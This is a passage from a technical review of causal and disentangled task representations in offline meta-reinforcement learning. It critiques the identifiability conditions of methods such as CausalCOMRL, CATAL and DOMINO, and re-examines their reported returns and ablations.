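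CausalCOMRL passes every variable to the policy, whereas AdaRL uses its graph to leave some out. CausalCOMRL also never sets an entry of z by hand during policy training, so it does not use interventions, which were the clearest benefit of the causal layers in CausalVAE.

### What is the auxiliary variable?

CausalVAE relied mostly on its labels, so the contents of u matter a great deal. In CausalCOMRL, u has four parts, which hold information about the task's goal, the state, the action and the reward. Zhang and colleagues sample each part from a Gaussian whose mean and variance match the corresponding values in the context. Because u has four parts, the 16 numbers of z could form four blocks of four, as in CausalVAE's pendulum example, but the CausalCOMRL paper doesn't describe the blocks.

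Cong and colleagues instead describe the method as relying on annotated task factors. This doesn't fit Zhang and colleagues' own account of the state, action and reward, which are already in the context and need no annotation. The goal is less clear, because each transition in their notation has a fifth entry, η, which they never define. If η is the goal, u does contain an annotation, at least where tasks have different target speeds or directions. In the hopper and walker families, though, only the dynamics differ, and none of the four parts of u is a mass or a friction coefficient, so u contains no annotated task factor whether or not η is the goal.

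If u comes entirely from the context, it also gives the encoder no new information about the task and adds only randomness from sampling.

CausalVAE's guarantee requires data that fit a model in which each factor zᵢ follows its own label uᵢ, the factors are independent of one another once u is known, and the decoder is a smooth function that loses no information about z. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* and related methods also rely on independence given an observed variable, as *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) explains in its review of them.

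The only explicit condition on the labels, that none equals zero, is too weak. If every label were 1 on every image, the condition would hold, but the prior would never change and the rotation problem would return. The labels must also vary, as the proof assumes.

CausalCOMRL's u easily meets these two conditions, since a sample from a continuous distribution varies and is almost never exactly zero. The independence requirement is harder to satisfy when u summarises the context. Suppose mass and friction are independent, each is equally likely to be low or high, and a cart moves slowly if either is high. Three of the four combinations make the cart slow, and mass is high in two of those three. A slow cart therefore has a two in three chance of high mass, but if its friction is low, its mass must be high. Mass and friction are no longer independent once we know the cart is slow, because speed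 is a common effect of both. The average state and reward in a robot's context are likewise common effects of its physical parameters.

Even if the guarantee applied, it would cover the wrong factors. The prior would tie one part of z to the goal, one to the state, one to the action and one to the reward. For the carts, the action part would follow the average push, so the prior would favor a model that reproduces the force encoder.

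Researchers could instead use each dataset's index as u, but a prior based on the index would change with the behaviour policy as well as the task.

The closest equivalent to the pendulum labels would be the true mass and friction of each training environment. A simulator can supply these, but in a real application someone would have to measure them. Correct labels would rule out the rotation problem and give each part of z a clear meaning. They still wouldn't help for the carts with separate pushes, where the force encoder matches the labels as well as the ratio encoder does.

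## Can each hidden factor get its own dimension, and when do the data allow it?

Correct labels for mass and friction would tie each part of z to one factor, but offline datasets rarely include them. Without labels, an encoder can tell every training task apart and still mix the factors. Suppose a cart is either light or heavy, its track has either low or high friction, and all four combinations are equally common. Two numbers can represent these tasks in more than one way:

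| Task | Separate representation | Mixed representation |
|---|---|---|
| Light, low friction | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Light, high friction | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Heavy, low friction | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Heavy, high friction | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The separate representation has two numbers, the first for mass and the second for friction. The mixed representation also has friction as its second number, but its first number is 1 when mass and friction are both low or both high, and 0 otherwise. Both representations identify the task exactly and use the same four points, so FOCAL's loss, which depends only on the distances between points, is the same for both.

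The difference matters when the agent meets a new combination of mass and friction. Suppose the training tasks include every combination except heavy carts with low friction. On high-friction tracks, the first entry of the mixed representation is 0 for light carts and 1 for heavy ones, so the policy may learn to treat 0 as a sign of low mass. The mixed representation of the new task is (0, 0), so a policy that did so would push the heavy cart as if it were light. The separate representation of the new task is (1, 0), and both entries have the same meaning as in training.

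Cong and colleagues found this kind of mixing when they trained CORRO on Half-Cheetah tasks with varying mass and friction. CORRO's representations distinguished the tasks, but their main directions of variation didn't match either factor. When only the mass varied, the representations of different tasks overlapped. This overlap is a separate problem, because rearranging z can't add information about mass that the encoder failed to capture.

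### Splitting the context into several vectors

Mu, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt at separation with a method called DOMINO. Its encoder reads the last ten states and actions and outputs N vectors of ten numbers each, where the user sets N to the number of factors. Besides predicting future states, the encoder maximises

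```
Σ I(cᵢ; trajectories from the same environment)  −  Σ I(cᵢ; cⱼ)  over pairs i ≠ j
```

The first sum rewards each vector cᵢ for identifying the environment, and the second penalises information that two vectors share.

Mu and colleagues argue for giving each factor its own vector because this could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate mutual information. They use InfoNCE, whose estimate can't exceed log K when it compares K samples. In several of their robot families, training combines five masses with five damping levels, giving 25 environments. A single vector that identifies the environment carries log 25 of information, so an accurate estimate requires K to be at least 25. With two independent vectors, one for each factor, K = 5 could be enough, though meeting these minimums doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate.

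A low penalty on shared information in DOMINO doesn't prove that two vectors share little, because InfoNCE gives only a lower bound. DOMINO also measures similarity by the angle between vectors. If two vectors both encode the mass but in perpendicular directions, their similarity is zero for every pair of episodes, and the penalty is zero too.

Still, the vectors did specialise to some extent. When mass and damping both varied, one vector distinguished masses much more clearly than damping levels, and the other did the reverse. Policies that used DOMINO's vectors also did better outside the training range than policies that used an unsplit context. The gain was 11% to 25% in the seven robot families with positive returns, though results varied widely between runs. It's less clear that this gain requires one vector per factor, because on a four-legged robot with three varying factors, DOMINO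 beat an earlier method even with the wrong value of N.

*Disentangled Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Cong, Yu and colleagues, 2024) uses a coarser split than one dimension per factor. It gives the goal and the physics separate parts of z and adds orthogonality constraints to limit overlap. The difference between rewards and next states can help separate the goal from the physics, but it doesn't help separate mass from friction, because both affect the next state.

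### Why independence can't identify the factors

DOMINO assumes that the true factors are independent and looks for independent vectors. The four carts show why this isn't enough. Knowing the mass, as in the separate representation, doesn't help predict the friction, and neither does knowing whether mass and friction match, as in the mixed one. Both representations have two independent entries, so a penalty on dependence can't favour one over the other.

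Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version for continuous factors. Given two or more independent factors, infinitely many one-to-one functions mix them so that every output depends on every factor while the joint distribution stays the same. As with a rotated VAE, the decoder can undo the mixing without changing the fit. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones.

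Unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Such assumptions might hold in practice, so Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets to check. The random seed and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the well-disentangled models seemed impossible to identify without labels.

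Knowing how two tasks differ would help with the carts, but knowing which transitions come from the same task wouldn't, because both representations already give each task a single point.

### How CATAL compares tasks

CATAL, Cong and colleagues' method, is designed to use such comparisons without information about what differs. Its encoder maps a single transition to a Gaussian over z, and a decoder predicts the next state and reward from the state, the action and an altered version of z. Training combines the decoder's prediction loss with two others.

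One is an independence penalty based on the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n sampled vectors, it is

```
HSIC(i, j) = tr(K H L H) / (n − 1)²
```

The matrix K contains the similarity of every pair of samples in dimension i, L does the same for dimension j, and H subtracts the averages. HSIC is high when samples that are alike in one dimension also tend to be alike in the other. Suppose similarity is 1 for equal values and 0 for different ones. With one sample from each of the four cart tasks, HSIC is 0 for both the separate and the mixed representation. If both dimensions encoded the mass, HSIC would be 4/9.

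The other loss is meant to choose between such representations. It compares two vectors, z and z°, and penalises any difference in dimensions whose factor has not changed:

```
consistency loss:  average over i of  (1 − Iᵢ) · (zᵢ − zᵢ°)²
```

Here Iᵢ is 1 if factor i differs between the tasks and 0 if it doesn't. Since nobody supplies these values, CATAL replaces them with a soft indicator computed from the difference δᵢ between the encoder's two means:

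```
Îᵢ = σ( (a + b·|δᵢ| + c·δᵢ²) / C )
```

Training adjusts a, b and c. The constant C keeps training stable, and σ is again the logistic function. A small difference in dimension i counts as noise, and the penalty pushes it towards zero. The penalty on that dimension weakens when the difference is large, because a large difference counts as a sign that the factor changed.

The same indicator determines what the decoder receives:

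```
z̃ᵢ = Îᵢ · zᵢ + (1 − Îᵢ) · (zᵢ + zᵢ°)/2
```

When a dimension seems unchanged between two tasks, Cong and colleagues replace both tasks' values in that dimension with their average, a step they call remapping. The decoder can then use only the remaining dimensions to predict any difference between the tasks' outcomes.

### One pair that differs only in friction

Suppose two light carts run on different tracks, one with low friction and one with high friction. The correct indicator is (0, 1), because the carts have the same mass but the friction differs. With a = −4, b = 8, c = 0 and C = 1, the soft indicator is 0.018 for a difference of 0 and 0.982 for a difference of 1.

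| | Separate | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors of the two tasks | (0, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Consistency loss, correct indicator | 0 | 0.5 |
| Soft indicator | (0.018, 0.982) | (0.982, 0.982) |
| Consistency loss, soft indicator | 0.009 | 0.018 |

The separate representation works as intended. If the encoder's mass entries were slightly off, say 0.05 and −0.05, remapping would replace both with almost exactly 0, and the decoder would learn to predict the difference in motion from the second entry.

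The correct indicator would penalize the mixed representation with a loss of 0.5, because the first entry changes although the mass doesn't. Remapping would also set that entry to 0.5 for both tasks, so the decoder could no longer recover the mass. But the soft indicator depends on the mixed vectors. Both entries differ, so it marks both factors as changed. The loss falls to 0.018, and the decoder receives the mixed vectors almost intact.

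The indicator's adjustable parameters make this worse. Raising a brings every Îᵢ close to 1, which drives the consistency loss to zero and gives the decoder all of z. No term in the published loss counteracts this by favoring indicators that detect unchanged factors. At that extreme, only the prediction and independence terms remain, and they can't separate the factors. Training may not go that far, since removing the consistency loss lowered CATAL's returns.

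The prediction loss also lets the encoder copy the outcome into z, as the speed encoder did, because the decoder predicts the outcome of the same transition the encoder reads. Outcomes differ between most transitions, so a dimension that stores the outcome looks like a changed factor, and remapping leaves it in place.

### What CATAL's theorem requires

Cong and colleagues prove that, under what they call mild conditions, CATAL's representation is disentangled, meaning that each dimension of z corresponds to one factor, up to reordering the dimensions and rescaling each one separately. Their model samples independent factors for one task, then picks a set of factors and resamples only those for the second task.

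The first condition is that pairs of tasks vary enough in which factors they share. Let S be the set of factors that stay the same in one pair of tasks, and S′ the set for another pair. For every factor, there must be some chance that it is the only one in both S and S′. With mass and friction, some pairs must differ only in friction and others only in mass. With damping as a third factor, pairs that share mass and friction can be combined with pairs that share mass and damping to single out mass.

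A factor that never changes can't satisfy this condition. If friction is the same in all training tasks, the data don't show what a different friction would do. Taken literally, the condition then fails for the other factors too, because friction belongs to every set of unchanged factors. We can avoid that by leaving friction off the list of factors, but the model still won't learn its effects.

The data also can't isolate a factor that changes in every pair of tasks, for the opposite reason. Suppose every pair differs in friction, while some pairs have the same mass. The encoder can learn a dimension for mass, because that dimension must stay constant whenever mass does. But the other dimension could encode either friction or whether mass and friction match. Neither has to stay constant in any pair, so the comparisons don't determine which one the encoder learns.

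This second failure may be very common. If researchers draw the mass and friction of each training task from continuous ranges, any two tasks will differ in both, and the condition fails for every factor. Comparing transitions within one task doesn't help, because neither factor changes there. A grid works better, since five masses and four friction levels give 20 tasks and 190 pairs, of which 70 differ in exactly one factor. Cong and colleagues' example of a recombination test has one training task with mass 1.0 and friction 0.3 and another with mass 1.2 and friction 0.5. That pair alone couldn't separate the factors, because both differ.

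To deal with the two failure cases, CATAL divides z into three parts. The first is for factors shared by all tasks, and the encoder keeps it constant. The second is for factors that vary in some pairs, and training applies the soft indicator only to this part. The third is for factors that vary in every pair, and it has no constraints. The policy receives the second and third parts. This division limits interference, but it doesn't recover the missing information. The encoder could also put a mixture of all the factors into the third part and leave the second empty without reducing consistency.

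### Given the changed factors, or guessing them

The theorem assumes that the set of changed factors is observed, but the method has to estimate this set from z, the vector it is meant to correct. The estimate is good only if z is already nearly disentangled, so the theorem doesn't apply to the method as trained.

*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar theorem for pairs of images, with the same condition on S and S′. The theorem requires knowing only how many factors changed, not which ones. An earlier guarantee, in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019), also required knowing which factors changed.

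In practice, Locatello and colleagues also guess how many factors differ between the two images in each pair. They measure how much the images differ in each dimension, take the midpoint between the largest and smallest differences, and average the two images' values in every dimension whose difference falls below it. They note that this always finds the right number if the encoder is already disentangled, but that there is no general proof for other encoders. Still, across five image datasets, their models were reliably better disentangled than unsupervised ones.

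The midpoint rule has an advantage over CATAL's indicator because it can't treat every dimension as changed unless all the differences are equal. It almost always averages at least one dimension, so a representation that mixes factors loses information and reconstruction gets worse. CATAL could use a similar rule, and it could also use transitions from the same task, for which the correct indicator is known to be zero in every dimension. Using same-task transitions alone wouldn't separate the factors from one another.

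When designers control the training environments, they can label which factors changed. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, did this for a four-legged robot, using one vector for the terrain and another for the robot's own properties, including payload, motor gains and delay. They ordered the training tasks so that each differed from the previous one in a single known factor, then updated only the vector for that factor. Each vector covers several related quantities, so payload and delay can still be mixed together.

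The vectors transferred to a real robot. Kim and colleagues recorded the robot on flat and wavy ground, with and without an extra 1.5 kg, and tried every combination of terrain vector and robot vector on each recording. Prediction errors were generally lower when the terrain vector came from a recording with the same terrain and the robot vector came from one with the same load, even if these were different recordings.

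In simulation, the two-vector policy did no better than a single-vector policy on familiar stairs, succeeding in 1,892 of 2,000 attempts compared with 1,905. With payloads and motor gains outside the training range, it succeeded 602 times compared with 500. On unfamiliar terrain the difference was larger, 281 to 149. These results are encouraging evidence for separation when someone supplies the changed factor, which is information CATAL lacks. Kim and colleagues collected all their data for the dynamics model with one walking policy, so the task couldn't be identified from differences between experts.

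### The theorem leaves out the behaviour policy

CATAL's theorem assumes that the state and action of each transition are independent of the task factors. This doesn't hold in Cong and colleagues' experiments, where each task's dataset comes from an agent trained on that task.

With the original two carts, each given its own push, the force changes exactly when the mass does. A dimension that records the force therefore has the same consistency loss as one that records the mass, and even a perfect indicator couldn't distinguish them.

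Disentangling factors and removing spurious features are therefore different goals. A representation could give mass, friction and the expert's pushing style a dimension each, and the policy might still rely on the pushing style. If each expert responds to both mass and friction, its style will differ between the two tasks in nearly every pair. Style then looks like a factor that varies everywhere, and CATAL reserves an unconstrained part of z for such factors and passes that part to the policy.

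### What one transition can reveal

The theorem also requires that, for any given state and action, the outcome determines all the task factors. Formally, the function from factors to outcomes must have a continuous inverse. A walking or hopping robot breaks this condition whenever it leaves the ground. Its next state then depends on its mass and joint torques but not on ground friction, so no encoder can recover the friction from that transition.

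This also interferes with the comparisons. Suppose the encoder outputs an average value for friction whenever the robot is in the air. Two airborne transitions from tasks with different friction will then seem to have the same friction, and an airborne and a grounded transition from the same task may seem to have different friction.

Even on the ground, one transition may be too little. Suppose a moving cart's speed follows

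```
v′ = v + a/m − k
```

where k is the speed it loses to friction in each step. If a push of 2 raises the speed by 0.5, the mass could be 2 with k = 0.5, or 1 with k = 1.5. A second transition resolves this. If a push of 4 raises the speed by 1.5, the two extra units of force added 1 to the gain, so m = 2 and k = 0.5.

A weaker and more realistic condition is that the whole context determines the factors, even if no single transition does. An encoder that reads several transitions jointly could then recover them. But CATAL applies its training losses to the vectors of single transitions, and averaging those vectors afterwards wouldn't solve the two-push problem in general. The behaviour policy also matters, since a policy that keeps the robot in the air or always pushes equally hard may never produce the necessary transitions.

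*Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (Yao, Xu et al., 2023) studies simultaneous views, such as an image and a sound recording, that each depend on only some of the hidden factors. It proves that contrastive learning can recover the block of information that a set of views shares. If we treated airborne and grounded transitions as two views of a task, their shared information would include the mass but not the friction, so mass could be isolated even if no pair of tasks differed in friction alone.

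The analogy is loose because the method has one encoder per view, so we would need to know which transitions were airborne, and because the views mustn't share other information, such as the expert's habits. The survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023) also describes a result for when the visible factors vary from one observation to the next. That fits a hopping robot better, but it requires observations to be a linear mixture of the factors.

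### When the factors are correlated

The independence penalty is harmless for the carts as long as all four combinations are equally common, but it can favor the wrong representation if heavy carts usually run on rough tracks. For example, say that of ten tasks, four have a light cart and low friction, four have a heavy cart and high friction, and the other two combinations occur once each. With one sample per task, HSIC is 0.11 for the separate representation and 0 for the mixed one. The mixed one has an HSIC of 0 because mass and friction match in four of the five tasks at each friction level.

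Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, proved a similar result for generative models with a fixed prior that treats all dimensions as independent. If the true factors are correlated, a disentangled model would generate rare combinations of factors more often than they occur in the data. Under the conditions of their theorem, a model can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled.

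Their experiments with image models support this. In one dataset they made an object's size depend strongly on the viewing angle. These two factors averaged 0.38 on a score where higher values mean that a pair is harder to separate, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. Without the correlation, the same two factors scored 0.08. Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor largely fixed the problem, and often gave perfect disentanglement scores, even though the pairs kept the correlation. Using 100 labels after training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17.

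Small task families make such correlations likely even if researchers draw every factor independently. With 20 training tasks, two independent factors have about a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44. Four factors form six pairs, so the chance that at least one pair is this strongly correlated is roughly one in four. Cong and colleagues use 20 training tasks per benchmark and vary several physical parameters.

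*Disentanglement of Correlated Factors via Hausdorff Factorized Support* (2022) replaces independence with the weaker requirement that every combination of values can occur, however rarely. For the ten carts, the separate and mixed representations both pass this test, because all four points occur in each, so it can't distinguish them. The test is more useful for continuous factors. If mass and friction can take any values in a square, rotating the representation by 45 degrees turns the square into a diamond, and some combinations of the new coordinates become impossible. But 20 tasks give only a rough outline of the shape.

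*Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Dunion, McInroe and colleagues, 2023) applies conditional independence to agents that learn from images. Its loss measures how much information one feature adds about another once the other's previous value and the last action are known. When the correlation between an object's colour and its motion changed after training, returns were on average 77% higher than with the same algorithm without this loss. The idea doesn't transfer directly to task factors. A cart's mass stays the same throughout a task, so its previous value determines its current value and no other feature can add information. The loss is therefore zero whether the representation separates the factors or mixes them.

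Comparing tasks that differ in one factor seems a better basis for separating factors than any form of independence. With the correct indicator, the consistency loss of the separate representation is zero no matter how strongly mass and friction are correlated. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle and Rodríguez López, 2024) takes a related approach that relies on each recorded change affecting only a few factors. For a cart, someone might note that a load was added or the track got wet, without measuring the new mass or friction. The theory then allows at least partial separation under further assumptions, including that the factors don't affect one another at the same moment.

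That last assumption can fail for physical parameters. Adding a load to a robot's body raises both its mass and its inertia, the resistance to being turned. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) allows hidden variables to cause one another, and proves that each can be recovered, except that it may remain mixed with some of its direct causes. An inertia dimension might therefore still contain some information about mass. The result also requires each environment to have a distribution of the hidden variables, but a task in these benchmarks has only one mass and one inertia.

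Disentanglement is also difficult to measure. Cong and colleagues support their claim of disentanglement with plots made by t-SNE, a technique that draws vectors in two dimensions while keeping close neighbours together. t-SNE uses only the distances between vectors, which don't change when z is rotated, so a representation that mixed mass and friction by a 45-degree rotation would give the same plot. Mu and colleagues plot each vector separately, which is more informative because they vary one factor at a time. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* uses numerical measures of disentanglement, and reports that predicting several steps ahead scores better than reconstruction, without any independence penalty.

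## Does the separation improve returns under unseen dynamics, and is the causal part responsible?

A method can raise returns even when its theory fails, so the experiments need a separate look. The main evidence on unseen dynamics comes from RIA, CausalCOMRL, CATAL and MetaSTAR, the method of Qian and colleagues that combines prediction of compressed future states with FOCAL's loss. MetaSTAR has no causal graph, and it trains its policy partly on data imagined by its prediction model. The tests differ a great deal:

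| Method | Test tasks with new dynamics | Context at test | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIA | values outside the training range | the agent's own last ten steps | 10 (3 for CaDM and TMCL) |
| CausalCOMRL | new tasks from the training distribution | offline data | 5 |
| CATAL | new values inside and outside the training range, and new combinations | offline data | not stated |
| MetaSTAR | new tasks from the training distribution | offline data, or the agent's own | 3 |

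Each run repeats the training with a new random seed. The ± figures below give the spread between runs.

### Returns outside the training range

RIA had to cope with the largest changes. On Half-Cheetah, Guo and colleagues multiplied mass and damping by 0.75 to 1.25 in training, then by 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 1.8 in the test. RIA had the highest return in all six families:

| Environment | CaDM | TMCL | RIA | RIA's gain over TMCL |
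|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −714 ± 21 | −691 ± 93 | −588 ± 64 | 15.0% |
| Ant | 1,660 ± 58 | 2,995 ± 244 | 3,298 ± 160 | 10.1% |
| Hopper | 845 ± 20 | 999 ± 23 | 1,057 ± 37 | 5.8% |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,877 ± 799 | 9,040 ± 1,065 | 10,859 ± 465 | 20.1% |
| Half-Cheetah with a disabled joint | 3,656 ± 856 | 3,999 ± 856 | 4,819 ± 409 | 20.5% |
| Slim Humanoid | 859 ± 24 | 2,099 ± 109 | 2,433 ± 465 | 15.9% |

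Individually, most of these gaps could be due to chance, because TMCL had only three runs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, only the hopper's gap is significant at the 5% level (Welch's t-test), although it is the smallest in percentage terms. The results are more convincing together, because RIA won all six comparisons, which would happen only about one time in 64 if the two methods were equally good. TMCL also had an advantage, because it chooses a prediction head for each new environment after seeing some data from it, and its returns were clearly lower without this step.

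At least one of the spreads is probably a copying error. CaDM and TMCL have the same spread, 856.2, on the disabled-joint task, and RIA has the same spread, 465.1, on both Half-Cheetah and Slim Humanoid.

CATAL's test outside the range seems milder. As an example, Cong and colleagues give training masses of 1.0 to 1.2 times the default and a test mass of 1.3. Several physical parameters vary in each family, and every method uses the same algorithm, BRAC, to train its policy. The results for the hopper and walker were:

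| Method | Hopper, inside the range | Walker, inside | Hopper, outside | Walker, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | 196.5 ± 26.4 | 185.3 ± 13.2 | 146.6 ± 18.2 | 132.4 ± 14.0 |
| FOCAL | 164.0 ± 17.2 | 225.8 ± 27.7 | 107.1 ± 19.4 | 178.4 ± 21.2 |
| CORRO | 261.8 ± 24.5 | 270.1 ± 17.1 | 212.8 ± 29.4 | 214.4 ± 21.4 |
| CSRO | 232.6 ± 19.6 | 297.8 ± 32.2 | 188.4 ± 14.7 | 230.3 ± 21.3 |
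| CATAL | 289.9 ± 22.7 | 318.3 ± 12.6 | 243.6 ± 29.3 | 256.3 ± 22.9 |

CATAL came first in every column. Outside the range, it led the next best method by 31 points on the hopper and 26 on the walker, each about the size of the spread between runs. We can't tell how likely such gaps are to arise by chance without knowing the number of runs.

The table gives less support to the idea that separate factors help a policy extrapolate. Outside the training range, CATAL lost 46 points on the hopper, while the other methods lost between 44 and 57. On the walker it lost 62, and the others lost between 47 and 68. CATAL's lead barely grew, because it was already 28 and 21 points inside the range. In the other two families, the lead over the next best method grew by 8 points on Ant and shrank by 19 on Half-Cheetah. CATAL seems to be better overall, but its returns fall about as much as those of the other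 methods when the values are unfamiliar.

New combinations of familiar values are a more natural test of separation, and only CATAL, of the four methods, was tested on them. CATAL outperformed all four baselines in all four families. However, Cong and colleagues show these results only as training curves and don't compare how much each method's performance dropped relative to familiar combinations, so CATAL's general advantage could explain this result too.

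### CausalCOMRL's "out-of-distribution" tasks

Zhang and colleagues report results for in-distribution ("IID") and out-of-distribution ("OOD") tasks. However, they drew all 40 environments in each family from one distribution, then trained on 20 and tested on the other 20. The "OOD" tasks are therefore new tasks from the training distribution, and a test mass would usually lie between two training masses.

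| Method | Hopper, training tasks | Hopper, new tasks | Walker, training tasks | Walker, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline PEARL | 265.0 ± 17.3 | 255.9 ± 13.2 | 356.1 ± 64.6 | 358.4 ± 61.0 |
| FOCAL | 213.7 ± 23.0 | 196.5 ± 21.6 | 312.4 ± 38.5 | 318.6 ± 57.2 |
| CORRO | 277.1 ± 5.5 | 250.8 ± 7.4 | 355.1 ± 78.2 | 368.1 ± 66.4 |
| CausalCOMRL | 291.7 ± 15.7 | 305.8 ± 13.4 | 448.5 ± 17.3 | 426.7 ± 26.3 |

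The hopper result is solid: CausalCOMRL beat the best baseline by 50 points on new tasks, about six times the standard error of the difference. On the walker, the gap of 59 points is less than twice its standard error, mainly because CORRO's runs varied so much.

New dynamics hardly lowered any method's returns. All three baselines did slightly better on the walker's new tasks than on its training tasks, and CausalCOMRL did better on the hopper's new tasks. These tests therefore mostly measure how well an agent controls the robot across the task family. On the walker, CausalCOMRL's lead was larger on the training tasks (92 points) than on the new ones (59), so better generalisation can't explain that lead. On the hopper, its lead grew from 15 points on the training tasks to 50 on the new ones.

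Zhang and colleagues cite CSRO and UNICORN but do not compare against either. Their strongest baseline on the hopper was Offline PEARL, which has no specific mechanism for handling context shift.

### What the causal layer adds to CausalCOMRL

An ablation removes part of a method and measures what happens to the result. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with and without the causal encoder, and with and without the contrastive losses (InfoNCE and the triplet loss with its extra term). Returns on new tasks were:

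| Version | Hopper | Walker | Ant-Dir | Half-Cheetah-Vel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal encoder, contrastive losses | 305.8 ± 13.4 | 426.7 ± 26.3 | 141.6 ± 17.7 | −35.0 ± 1.2 |
| Plain encoder, contrastive losses | 310.7 ± 15.3 | 365.0 ± 86.0 | 112.6 ± 24.3 | −52.2 ± 3.7 |
| Causal encoder only | 297.3 ± 23.5 | 416.0 ± 14.7 | 90.0 ± 13.4 | −36.2 ± 2.0 |
| Plain encoder only | 285.6 ± 20.4 | 421.6 ± 30.1 | −3.1 ± 14.1 | −89.2 ± 8.2 |

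On the hopper, the causal encoder makes no clear difference. It lowers the return by 5 points with the contrastive losses and raises it by 12 without them, both well within the spread.

On the walker, the causal encoder appears to add 62 points when the contrastive losses are present. But the plain encoder's returns in that comparison have a spread of 86, and a single failed run could explain it. For example, four returns of about 403 and one of 211 would produce this mean and spread. Without the contrastive losses, the plain encoder did slightly better than the causal one. The causal part might still make training more reliable, but five runs are too few to show it.

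The plain encoder, which has neither a causal layer nor contrastive losses, beat every baseline in the paper on both robots with changed dynamics. It accounts for about 60% of CausalCOMRL's gain over the best baseline on the hopper and about 90% on the walker. This part of the gain must come from something the plain and causal versions share. Both learn by reconstruction, then freeze the encoder before training the policy with SAC. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether the baselines also used SAC, so the policy-learning algorithm could be part of the explanation.

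This result also fits poorly with the theory of spurious features. Full reconstruction rewards an encoder for storing the behaviour policy's action patterns, yet here it did better than CORRO, which is designed to remove them. This may be because those patterns were still informative in the test contexts.

The causal encoder clearly improved returns only on Ant-Dir and Half-Cheetah-Vel. Without the contrastive losses, it added 93 and 53 points, respectively, many times the standard error. With them, it added 29 and 17 points, and the evidence is strong only for Half-Cheetah-Vel. Zhang and colleagues describe both families as varying in dynamics as well as reward, but the only difference they specify between tasks is the target direction or speed.

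Even these gains may not come from the causal graph. The causal encoder also receives an auxiliary variable u, part of which describes the task's goal, and a standard autoencoder does not. If u contains the true target speed, the causal encoder is given what the standard autoencoder must infer. That would fit the pattern in the table, where the gains are clear in the two families in which a goal identifies the task and unclear where only the physics does. But it's unclear whether u contains the true goal. Isolating the graph's effect would require giving the standard autoencoder the same u and priors.

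### CATAL's ablation

Cong and colleagues removed CATAL's independence penalty, consistency loss and remapping, first one at a time and then all together. They describe a version called CATAL-R, which lacks only the remapping, but no row of their table has that label. Two rows have the label CATAL-I instead, the name of the version without the independence penalty. Presumably one of them is CATAL-R. Returns outside the training range were:

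| Version | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CATAL | −184.2 ± 6.4 | 243.6 ± 29.3 | 256.3 ± 22.9 |
| No consistency loss | −213.5 ± 15.3 | 146.1 ± 21.7 | 178.4 ± 19.2 |
| First row labelled CATAL-I | −251.5 ± 30.4 | 159.9 ± 31.6 | 164.2 ± 19.2 |
| Second row labelled CATAL-I | −238.9 ± 27.8 | 171.6 ± 28.3 | 176.4 ± 21.1 |
| None of the three | −208.7 ± 16.4 | 161.2 ± 13.8 | 150.3 ± 24.3 |

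The two rows have similar values, so the labelling error makes little difference. The results support CATAL's added parts more strongly than the previous ablation supported the causal layer. Removing all three parts lowers the return by 82 points on the hopper and 106 on the walker, to below the best baselines, so CATAL's lead depends on them.

It's harder to say what each part contributes. On Half-Cheetah, removing any one of the three parts lowered the return more than removing all of them. On the hopper, versions with two parts scored between 15 points below and 10 points above the version with none, but adding the third raised the return by at least 72. The parts may depend on each other, since the consistency loss and the remapping use the same indicator of which factors changed. A more ordinary explanation is that the loss weights suited the full method and the reduced versions would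 have needed different ones.

The ablation also doesn't show that separating the factors causes the gain. The version without the three parts is trained only to predict the outcome of a transition it has already read, which the speed encoder can do by copying. It has no loss that pushes different transitions from one task toward the same z. The consistency loss and the remapping both smooth out small differences between vectors, so the gain may simply come from a steadier z. FOCAL's loss might have a similar benefit without assigning factors to dimensions, but Cong and colleagues didn't test that combination.

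They also did not measure how well each reduced version separates the factors. The case would be stronger if returns rose with a measure of disentanglement. A version that kept the same information in z but mixed its dimensions would test the idea more directly.

Kim and colleagues came closer to such a test with a four-legged robot, whose policy coped better with unfamiliar conditions when it had two separate vectors instead of one. But that result supports separation when labels for the changed factor are available, and CATAL has to infer them.

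### RIA's causal weight and the true labels

RIA's most useful comparison is with a version that had true environment labels. Guo and colleagues kept the same relational head and settings but used the labels to decide which vectors should be similar. The labels showed which trajectories shared an environment, but not its mass or damping. The two versions achieved comparable returns.

RIA's weight w therefore seems to be a good substitute for labels in these environments. In a further check that supports this, Guo and colleagues compared vectors from an environment of mass 1 with vectors from environments of various masses. The estimated similarity was above 0.6 for pairs from the same environment and clearly lower for other pairs. Without w in training, many pairs from different environments also had high similarity.

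The version with labels did about as well without estimating any causal effect. The benefit apparently comes from knowing which trajectories belong together, whether from labels or from causal estimates. In offline meta-reinforcement learning, each dataset already belongs to a known task, so RIA's main causal component would add little.

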